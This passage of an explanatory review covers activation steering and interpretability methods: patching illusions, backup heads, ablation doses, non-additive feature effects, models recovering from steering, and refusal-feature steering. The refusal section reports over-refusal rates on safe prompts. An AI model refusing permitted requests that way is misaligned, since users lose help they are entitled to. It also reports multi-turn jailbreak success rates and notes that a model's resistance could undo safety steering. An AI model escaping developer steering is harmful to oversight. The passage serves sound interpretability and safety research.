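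Makelov and colleagues looked for a single direction that carries the position signal. Their method adjusts a direction until patching it makes the model answer as if the two names had come in the opposite order. They applied it to the running sum after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through, and to the neurons in layer 8, which, according to the earlier work, contribute little to the task.

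The model's preference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. It averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the repeated one. The table gives the average share of this preference that each patch removed. When that share is above 100%, the model usually prefers the repeated name.

| What the patch copied | Neurons in layer 8 | Running sum after layer 8 |
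|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running sum, all three patches had similar effects, as expected of a direction that carries the signal in unedited runs. In the neurons, patching the direction removed nearly half of the model's preference, but leaving out the disconnected part eliminated most of this effect. Copying all the neurons at once even strengthened the right answer slightly.

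These neurons have many disconnected directions. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a running sum with only 768 coordinates, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space have no effect on what it writes. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is hard to explain if the original direction reflects something the layer learned.

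"Disconnected" has a looser meaning for the running sum, because at least one later component reads each direction in it. In this case, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three main name movers do not read. They recommend searching for directions in the running sum because everything computed earlier for a token must pass through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. This is somewhat reassuring for SAE steering, since researchers often train SAEs on the running sum. But Makelov and colleagues say only that the running sum is less prone to the problem, and they still advise checking which components write to a direction and which read from it.

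### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling these results illusions. Wu and colleagues, who had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, argued that the results are facts about how networks represent information and that a good method should find them.

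Their main argument is that dropping the disconnected part can also make a good direction look bad. Their example is a toy network from the original paper with activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which copies its input x to the output through the third coordinate. Patching this coordinate from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 correctly gives an output of 5. But part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is disconnected, because some combined changes to h₂ and h₃ cancel out in the output. Removing that part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of only 1.8.

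However, the 1.8 depends on the length of the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues left it at its own length, about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale directions to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss entirely. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives the full output of 5.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though. Removing the disconnected part of this network's bad direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, and rescaling what remains also gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, so the bad direction keeps its full effect too. Without rescaling, both directions lose most of their effect, and the good one loses more. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test does not separate good directions from bad ones in this network.

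Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, because rotating the network's coordinates would give the bad direction the role of the good one. They add that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as a layer's neurons and the running sum.

Wu and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. Patching the direction in the neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They note that a preference measured in logits can fall by half without any real change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. The change in the actual experiment was much larger, starting from a preference of about 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of about half is substantial for one component, because several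 components often share a signal and three such shifts would change the answer.

In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger GPT-2 model swap one fact for another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The criticism is stronger here because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The direction may only make the model return the other answer in that pair, and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other facts.

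The two sides agree on much of the rest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect-object task, patching the neurons changed the answer in about 4% of cases and patching the running sum changed it in 70%, close to the original results. Wu and colleagues also expect directions like the one in layer 8 to be common. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch might disturb only one of them. They consider this unlikely, partly because similar directions should exist in every layer of neurons that lies between two communicating components.

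Even if two signals cancel each other out, the patch makes the neurons contribute something to the answer that they don't contribute in unedited runs. So after a successful amplification, we still need separate evidence that the model normally uses the same route, such as a comparison with patching the whole component.

### Removing a component that has a backup

A feature can matter even if removing it changes nothing, because other parts of the model may produce the same effect. In the robbery example, B could do this because it was already active. In a language model, other components may also change what they do when something is removed. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single prediction, unlike when a model corrects itself in words later in its answer.

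In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small relies on three main name-mover heads, and Kevin Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads that compensate when researchers disable the main ones. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). On their prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 2.57 on average. Removing all three main heads lowered this margin by only about 11%, to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

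The 11% understates how much the main heads matter. Removing them and the backups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each group alone. We would expect this from redundant components, since each group makes up for some of the loss when the other is missing.

Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while freezing the backups at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response to the removal causes part of the recovery.

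Transformers rescale the running sum before passing it to later components, so removing one contribution can make the remaining ones larger. To test whether this explained the result, Gong and colleagues repeated the measurement with the scaling fixed at its original values. The effect of removing a backup still grew by about 80% as much as before, so rescaling accounts for only a small part of the change.

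Backups can be hard to find while the model is intact. A head might output nothing unless the main heads fail, so removing it from the intact model has no effect, just as with a head that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model, including their activations and the effect of removing them one at a time, can be identical whether the head is a backup or never does anything.

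Gong and colleagues therefore looked for heads whose removal matters more once the main heads are gone. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. So the backups respond to the loss of the main heads specifically, not to damage in general.

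The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. Gong and colleagues tested whether their score predicts how much each head contributes to the repair, using four groups of heads and twelve tests. The correlation was positive in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. These results are also about whole attention heads. SAE features could have further redundancy because concepts can be split across them.

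### Whether self-repair comes from how researchers ablate

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair may involve no repair. On their account, some components, which they call counterweights, already push against the main component in the intact model, and removing the main component ends this opposition.

Suppose the main head adds 3 to the margin, other components add 1, and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the main head adds. The margin is 3 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.5. Without the main head, the counterweight subtracts nothing, and the margin is 1. Removing a contribution of 3 has lowered the margin by only 1.5. It looks as if another component made up half the loss, although the counterweight's rule hasn't changed.

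To tell a counterweight from a backup that switches on, one has to weaken the main component gradually. Ahmad and colleagues do this with pairs of prompts that have opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one. If m is the midpoint between a component's values on the two prompts, and Δ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on this one, then clamping the component to u gives a dose of

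d = 2(m − u)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component at its original value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the other prompt.

Zero ablation is not always equivalent to a dose of 0. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. For the true statement, m = 4 and Δ = −2, so clamping the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4. This pushes the neuron well past its usual value for "false" instead of only removing the signal for "true".

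SAE features are usually inactive, so a feature might have the value 5 on one prompt and 0 on the other. By the formula, zero ablation on the first prompt then gives a dose of −1, which sets the feature to exactly its value on the other prompt. The model produces this value by itself, but the ablation is still a full swap and not a neutral removal.

Other common methods have the same problem. Replacing a component's value with its average over a balanced set of prompts gives a typical dose close to 0, but individual doses vary. For one of the main name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, 40% of prompt pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to +1, compared with 8% for another. Copying the value from a randomly chosen prompt in a balanced set is closer to either leaving the signal alone or reversing it, with equal probability. Two studies that report "removing" a head may therefore have made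 quite different changes.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the dose to these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions. If the contributions follow a straight line, they have the form

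E(d) = a + γd

where a is the part that does not depend on the main neurons and γ is the strength of the connection. A negative γ means that the contribution grows as the main signal weakens, which makes the component a counterweight.

For 68 of the 81 directions, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers chose directions associated with words about truth and falsity, so this proportion may not hold for other components. The fitted straight lines predicted 65% to 91% of the variation at intermediate doses that the researchers had left out of the fit. A slightly curved line predicted it even better, so the responses were smooth but not exactly straight. The straight line failed at doses beyond −1.

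On the indirect-object task, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two of the main name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the change. Five of these were heads they list as backups, while two other backups barely responded. The strongest response (γ = −0.89) came from a head that other researchers had already found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. The next strongest was −0.13.

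These results fit much of what Gong and colleagues observed. The backups contributed +0.57 before any removal, so as a group they were not dormant, and their response grew gradually as more main heads were removed. Even the freezing experiment fits both accounts. In the example above, freezing the counterweight at −1.5 after removing the main head would lower the margin from 1 to −0.5, and freezing a true backup would also lower it.

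The two studies also changed the model in different ways, so it is hard to say how much of the rise from +0.57 to +1.68 counterweights can explain. Gong and colleagues removed three heads and counted the backups' direct contributions, while Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two heads and measured each later head's total effect. Ahmad and colleagues also say their work does not rule out components that switch on only after an ablation.

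The difference matters to a developer mainly when predicting what will happen. If a component's response follows a connection that already exists, the model's weights may reveal it in advance. In the four larger models, the more closely the main neurons' output matched what a later component reads, the more strongly that component tended to respond, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This does not conflict with the proof by Gong and colleagues, because the measurements it covers do not include such comparisons of weights. If a component switches on only after a removal, the developer may have to carry out the removal to find it.

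On both accounts, a component can contribute a lot to a behaviour even though removing it changes little. A developer who clamps one feature to zero and sees no change therefore still has to test it together with the features that might compensate for it. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusal, a safety behaviour, also involves redundant features, some of which stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones.

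## Whether the effect holds at other strengths, in combination and over a long answer

A developer who has found a feature that steers a model has often tested it at only one strength, without other edits and on short answers. In use, the developer may need to raise the strength, combine several edits, or keep the feature clamped while the model writes for pages. A control is stable if the developer can predict its effect under these changes, even if the effect itself varies. For example, a feature whose influence levels off at high strength is stable if it levels off in the same way on new prompts.

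### Why more of a direction should mean more of a concept

Steering usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. Chris Olah of Anthropic distinguishes two parts of this idea. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that the amount of a direction reflects how strongly a concept is present, or how confident the model is that it is. A text that only hints that today is Monday should produce less of the Monday direction than a text that states it. The second, "composition as addition", is that the model represents two concepts together by adding their directions.

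If a concept's intensity depends on the scale of its feature, increasing the feature should produce more of the concept, and making it negative should produce less. This roughly holds in many experiments, but *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that earlier studies found steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect on a minority of samples. Researchers have variously attributed this to spurious correlations, directions that separate the examples poorly, and the local geometry of the concept.

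Increasing the steering strength can also affect more than the target concept. *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes a common criticism that adding a vector can greatly change the activation's length and push it outside the range the model normally produces. Suppose the added vector is perpendicular to the original activation h and three times as long. The new activation is then √10 times as long as h, or about 3.2 times. After the usual rescaling, later components receive the original content at about 32% of its former size. Some newer methods keep the length fixed by rotating the activation towards the concept, but the original content still shrinks as the angle grows.

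### One direction that steers four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested both of Olah's ideas on ordinary language models. Hewitt trained steering vectors by gradient descent, adjusting each vector in small steps to make the wanted responses more likely. The training also penalised changes to the model's output probabilities.

In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single direction v that steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered it towards the first task alone, adding α₂v towards the second alone, and so on. One task was to answer in a negative tone. A developer who tried the direction only at the strength for that task would reasonably label it "negative sentiment", but the label would be wrong at the other three strengths.

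A few neurons are enough to show how this could happen. Let s be the strength of the edit, and suppose three later neurons together contribute

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

to some behaviour. The total is zero up to s = 1, rises to 1 at s = 2, returns to zero at s = 3 and stays there. Three more neurons with thresholds at 3, 4 and 5 could promote a different behaviour that peaks at s = 4. Later layers contain thousands of neurons, so a search over directions has a great deal to work with.

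One objection is that such a vector is unnatural, because a search for a direction with four effects may find one that the model never uses, whereas an SAE feature or a difference in means comes from activations the model produced by itself. Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural, since averages of activations in a high-dimensional space are also odd, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that a good formal definition of naturalness may exist, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial to propose one.

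Good steering is weak evidence that a direction is natural, because Makelov and colleagues showed that a search can find a direction that changes the answer through a route the model does not normally use. A developer can't rely on naturalness for protection without some way to measure it.

The experiment also doesn't show how common such directions are. Hewitt accepts that the model may treat some directions linearly, and argues only against relying on this. The result means that we can't infer a feature's effect at one strength from its effect at another just because the feature is a direction.

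### Published features at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for similar changes in features that nobody had optimised to show them. They used published SAEs for small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. They scaled each feature's decoder direction to length 1, multiplied it by c, and added it to the activation at every token. In the Qwen model, activations on the test prompts had an average length of about 1,577, so a c of 500 adds a vector about a third as long.

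One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model denied having personal thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each strength.

| Strength c | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The left half of the table fits the feature's label, but the right half does not, because amplifying a disclaimer feature should not make disclaimers disappear. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words associated with introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

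However, much of this text was poor. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check, which detects very short answers and words or characters repeated many times in a row, flagged none of the answers at +500. The case also failed the criteria for a change of voice that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had registered in advance.

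Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's evidence from Gemma is cleaner. When they steered a feature with a similar label to −200, the share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text remained almost as varied as before. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. They describe this as one voice replacing the other, but at least 61% of the steered answers must have contained both. A negative push should reduce disclaimers, but a developer would not expect the new voice from the label. The sample was small, with 36 answers to three prompts at each strength.

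Two other Qwen features show why we have to read the answers as well as count words. For a feature about humans creating art, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 98.6% at +500, then fell slightly to 91.7%. That is close to what we would expect from intensity as scaling. For a feature about metaphysical questions, the share fell to 1.4% at the highest strength, where 88.9% of the answers were loops or meaningless strings of tokens. From the word count alone, we could mistake this for another change of voice.

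Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 Qwen features most associated with this style and found no further coherent change of voice. They do not conclude that such changes are rare. In this model, steering usually damaged the text before it was strong enough to alter the style, so the screen had little chance of finding a change of voice in undamaged text.

### Why the effects of two features need not add up

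The SAE decoder is linear, so the changes that two features make to the activation add up, but their effects on the output may not add up because the later layers are nonlinear.

Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(x − 4), where x is normally zero and amplifying either of two features adds 3 to it. Amplifying one feature leaves the output at zero, because 3 is below the threshold of 4. Amplifying both raises x to 6 and the output to 2. A developer who had only tested the features separately would have predicted no effect from amplifying both.

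Overlapping directions add to the problem. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that intervening on one concept then also affects others.

In a second, more extreme experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well towards their own task, but whose sum steered it selectively towards an unrelated third task. This shows that testing two edits separately can't guarantee the result of combining them. Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, so the caveat about the first experiment applies here too, and the result doesn't show how far off a developer would usually be when predicting a combined effect from separate tests.

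### How well summed effects predict joint effects

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this for ordinary SAE features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token position and removed random subsets of them, keeping the rest of the activation fixed, including the reconstruction error. They then recorded the effect on an output score, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

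Sixteen features have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible subsets. The researchers sampled 384 for each prompt and used 256 of them to fit the simplest possible model:

predicted output = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over the features kept

Each feature has a single number θᵢ for its effect, whatever other features are present. Predictions made by summing these numbers were then tested on the remaining 128 subsets. The main measure is the share of the variation in the output that the predictions fail to explain. It is zero if the effects add up perfectly, and a value of 0.05 means that the summed effects explain 95% of the variation.

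In their main tests, Ma and colleagues used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. With 1,000 prompts per task, the median unexplained share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% in the fairly late layers they chose for this comparison, so summed effects predicted joint effects well there. In the earliest layers they examined in these models, the share was between 11% and 32%. It usually fell with depth, probably in part because fewer layers remained to combine the features nonlinearly, but for copying in Llama it rose from 20% to 26%.

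The effects add up partly because of the features themselves. Ma and colleagues compared the SAE features with random rotations, which mix the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same total. Effects added up better for the SAE features in all 18 combinations of model and task. For verb agreement in Mistral, adding the separate effects left 2.2% unexplained with the features and 12% with the rotated versions.

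Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predictions further, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996. But a developer then has to fit many more numbers, because 16 features have 120 pairs and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

These results come from removing features that were already active. Steering usually adds something the model would not have produced, and adding up the effects of individual directions predicted their combined effect much less well in a test of steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 steering directions from a published method called CorrSteer, each at a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions under 1,024 combinations of them. The summed effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including interactions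 between pairs of directions still left 39% unexplained.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from steering itself. The directions acted at different layers, so each edit changed the activations that later edits were added to. The measure also changed from logits, which vary smoothly, to the number of right answers, which changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. The size of the edits matters too, since effects in the earlier tests added up better in eight of nine cases when the researchers removed only half of each feature's contribution. A developer can therefore trust the sum of separate effects more for small edits at one late layer than for many strong edits spread through the model.

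### Three features that break recipes only together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested a combination of three features in the Qwen model, which had nearly perpendicular directions and were labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder at the cosmos. Pushing any one of them to −500 left the answers intact when the model wrote a tomato soup recipe, explained a car engine or described how to change a tyre. When all three were pushed to −500 at once, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the details, and the engine explanation got stuck in a loop.

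The combined edit is larger, with a total length of about 955. That is almost the same as for a single feature at −1000, so a fair comparison needs other edits of about that size. The researchers counted answers with these placeholder codes under four such edits.

| Edit | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together, c = −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone, c = −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
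| 50 random directions, c = −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features, c = −500 | 0 of 360 |

The random directions show that the size of the push doesn't explain the codes, and the other sets of three show that suppressing three features isn't enough to produce them. However, the five other sets caused more looping and broken text than the original three features did, so the sets differ in the kind of damage they cause. The comparison with the philosophy feature alone is less certain, because its confidence interval overlaps with the joint edit's.

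In Gemma, pushing three features to +200 together made 58.3% of the answers to practical questions degenerate. Random directions of the same total length made 1.7% degenerate, and pushing one of the features to +200 alone made none degenerate.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the features individually substitutable but jointly necessary, because they think the model makes up for the loss of one with the other two. But the experiment doesn't establish that the features are necessary, because it didn't remove them. Adding −500 times a direction subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature was active, and the researchers had chosen these features because they were more active on introspective questions than on recipes. The experiment does show that a joint edit can do damage that the separate edits gave no sign of. Testing whether the model needs any of the three features to write a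 recipe would require clamping them to zero.

Matching the edits in size also showed that a second effect, which had seemed to require all three Qwen features together, was largely due to strength. Pushing all three to +500 put philosophical words into 32 of 36 practical answers, while pushing the philosophy feature alone to +500 put them into none of 45. Pushing that feature alone to +1000, which matches the joint edit in size, put them into 25 of 45.

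### When a steered model returns to the question

The effect of a constant edit can change over a long answer because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model can sometimes recover while the steering continues. They asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain how to do 38 different things, and amplified an unrelated SAE feature on every token of the answer. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while amplifying a feature for body positions, the model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The second attempt was better but still contained a stray reference to optics.

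A second language model split each answer into attempts, wherever the answering model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

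This recovery takes place over many tokens and is visible in the text, unlike compensation by backup components, which can happen within a single prediction. Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, and stronger steering tended to produce repetition instead. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. A sentence in the prompt can therefore make the effect of the same clamp less lasting.

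McKenzie and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model by comparing its activations on answers paired with the right question and on the same answers paired with the wrong one. They picked out 26 features that differed. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%. First attempts were about as good as before, so the change seems to have affected restarts more than the writing in general. Setting random features with similar activity to zero did not reduce recoveries. On 20 new questions, setting the 26 features to zero cut recoveries by 30% to 45%.

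The 26 features therefore causally affect restarts, but most restarts happened without them. About half of the features were more active on mismatched answers, and the rest were less active. For these reasons, McKenzie and colleagues do not call the set a monitoring mechanism.

A further control suggests that a model may not need to detect anything unusual in its activations to restart its answer. The researchers took the off-topic openings that steering had produced and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test, so reading off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart. Steering made attempts at correction less successful, with the unsteered model succeeding in about 95% of its attempts and the steered model in about half.

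What keeps the model on topic afterwards is less clear. One possibility is that the corrected text itself helps, because a model tends to continue in the way a text has begun. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes of recovery, scoring the relevance of what the steered model wrote:

| What the steered model wrote | Average score |
|---|---|
| An answer from the beginning | 8.7 |
| The continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
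| The text that followed its own correction | 54.5 |

An on-topic opening of the same length therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could guide the answer better than a generic opening does, or from some internal process that counteracts the steering. Selection could also contribute, because McKenzie and colleagues define recovery as a restart that leads to a better attempt. The natural text may therefore come from cases that had already gone well, whereas the other continuations were not selected for success.

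Related work gives little reason to prefer the internal explanation. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their activations, and found that the results were "fairly messy" and that other factors accounted for much of the apparent introspection.

The 3.8% figure includes only recoveries that the model announces, not cases where it drifts back to the question without comment. McKenzie and colleagues also deliberately steered with features irrelevant to the request, and they leave open what happens when the feature concerns honesty or harmful content. They point out that the same resistance could protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, but could also undo steering that a developer added for safety.

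### Steering that fades during the answer

A constant edit can also fail by working too well. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, found that holding an SAE feature at a constant strength often made Gemma 2 models repeat one word, as in "Since Since Since". Xie's remedy was to reduce the strength with each new token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

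Here t counts the tokens written so far, α is the initial strength, and ω and k control how fast it falls. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 on the first token, 75 on the second, 22 on the third and below 1 by the ninth. Xie used similar settings on school mathematics problems. Xie also rescaled each steered activation to its original length, so the comparison with constant steering may not isolate the effect of the decay.

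When Xie steered with a feature associated with reasoning and let the strength fade over the answer, the models worked through problems step by step without being shown examples. This steering also outperformed difference-in-means steering on the mathematics benchmarks, though Xie ran each experiment only once. The steering had almost ended after the first few words, so the models must have kept working step by step by following the text they had already written. Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the prompt.

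For instructions about format, Xie kept the strength constant. Steering with a single feature made the larger instruction-tuned Gemma model write entirely in lowercase in up to 92% of cases. A model can break such a rule at any token, just as it can break a rule against giving dangerous information. Fading the strength suits behaviour that continues once the model has begun it. To keep a behaviour absent throughout a long answer, the developer has to either keep steering and risk repetition, or let the strength fade and rely on the text already written to prevent the behaviour.

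## What else changes when a refusal feature is amplified

A developer who amplifies a refusal feature throughout an answer to stop a model from giving dangerous information also needs to know what else the edit changes. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the target behaviour and nothing else. Researchers can't check every other behaviour, so they measure changes in a selection of them, and a claim that an edit is specific applies only to the behaviours they measured.

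Refusal is a demanding test of steering because developers want more refusals on some prompts but not on others. Amplifying a refusal feature can make the model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. It can also make the model worse at tasks unrelated to refusal.

### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues took their candidate refusal features from a single prompt, which asked Phi-3 Mini how to make a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 on 250 test prompts and kept the one that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts. Their SAE reads the activation after layer 6, where SAE training had worked far better than at the other layers they tried.

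They measured refusals mainly on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of which hide their purpose in role play or a hypothetical story. They also used XSTest, which adds short, safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. They tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their baseline was a system prompt telling the model to be responsible and to refuse users who keep trying to get around its safety instructions.

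| | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At a setting of 10, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as the best balance, steering raised refusals of safe WildGuard prompts by 35 percentage points and of unsafe ones by 32. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 points without steering, 50 at 10, and 28 at 12. Amplifying the feature therefore made the model more likely to refuse in general, but no better at telling which prompts to refuse.

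The trade-off also depends on what share of prompts are unsafe. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were unsafe, and refusal rates matched those on WildGuard, clamping the feature at 12 would make the model refuse about 38 more unsafe prompts and about 6,200 more safe ones. Ordinary users would probably see fewer needless refusals, because many of WildGuard's safe prompts imitate jailbreaks.

The system prompt raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts much less than amplifying the feature did, but it left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged. It may also have worked better against attacks that approach a harmful request gradually over several turns. These attacks succeeded in 56% of conversations with no defence, 33% with the feature at 12, and 29% with the system prompt. But in another run with what appears to be the same system prompt, they succeeded in 71%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the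 discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge, so these multi-turn figures are a poor basis for ranking the two methods.

The runner-up feature in the search gave a better tradeoff. Also clamped to 12, it raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 79.1% and refusals of safe ones to only 19.5%, which widened the gap to 60 points. MMLU fell to 57.5% and GSM8K to 76.9%. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen their main feature for its effect on unsafe prompts, and they might have chosen the runner-up if they had also counted side effects. Clamping both features to 12 gave the worst results. The model refused 90% of safe prompts, and its MMLU score fell to 26%, about what guessing would give.

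### Why refusals do not explain the lost scores

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the steered model's answers to the benchmark exam questions and found none, so the lower scores don't just reflect over-refusal.

The losses were also not concentrated in sensitive subjects. At a clamp of 12, accuracy fell by 54 points in high-school world history, 48 in marketing and 41 in high-school computer science. The steered model still answered, but it chose option C far more often than any other. The right answers are spread about evenly over the four letters, so always choosing C would score about 25%. The steered model scored 36%, which is closer to that than to its original score.

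Reconstruction error is not the cause either. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions without steering, it still scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K.

Results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show even more clearly that a model can lose much of its ability with only a small rise in over-refusal. Raising a refusal feature from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of safe WildGuard prompts from 12% to 16%. GSM8K accuracy, which was 79% without steering, fell from 61% to 7%.

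### Whether the damage is special to refusal

There are at least three possible explanations for these losses. Refusal may be entangled with general ability, so that increasing one reduces the other. The clamp may push the feature outside its normal range, to a value that later layers cannot process correctly. Or the value itself may be harmless, but the clamp may activate the feature where it interferes with the task, such as in the middle of a calculation.

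O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, and found that the benchmark losses could be even greater than with the refusal feature. The model brought philosophers into unrelated answers and credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers concluded that the losses came from feature steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

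The philosophy feature is an imperfect control, though. It came from the same list of features active during the refusal, and one feature can't represent all the others. Clamping it at 12 also affected refusal itself. It lowered refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 34% in the initial search and raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 30%.

Anthropic's earlier *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, the model's MMLU accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply at more extreme strengths. None of these features was chosen for a connection with refusal, so strong steering can damage general ability even when the feature is unrelated to refusal.

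The same study found side effects at steering strengths where MMLU scores stayed roughly stable, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed them. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while steering a feature about immigration changed it by only 4.

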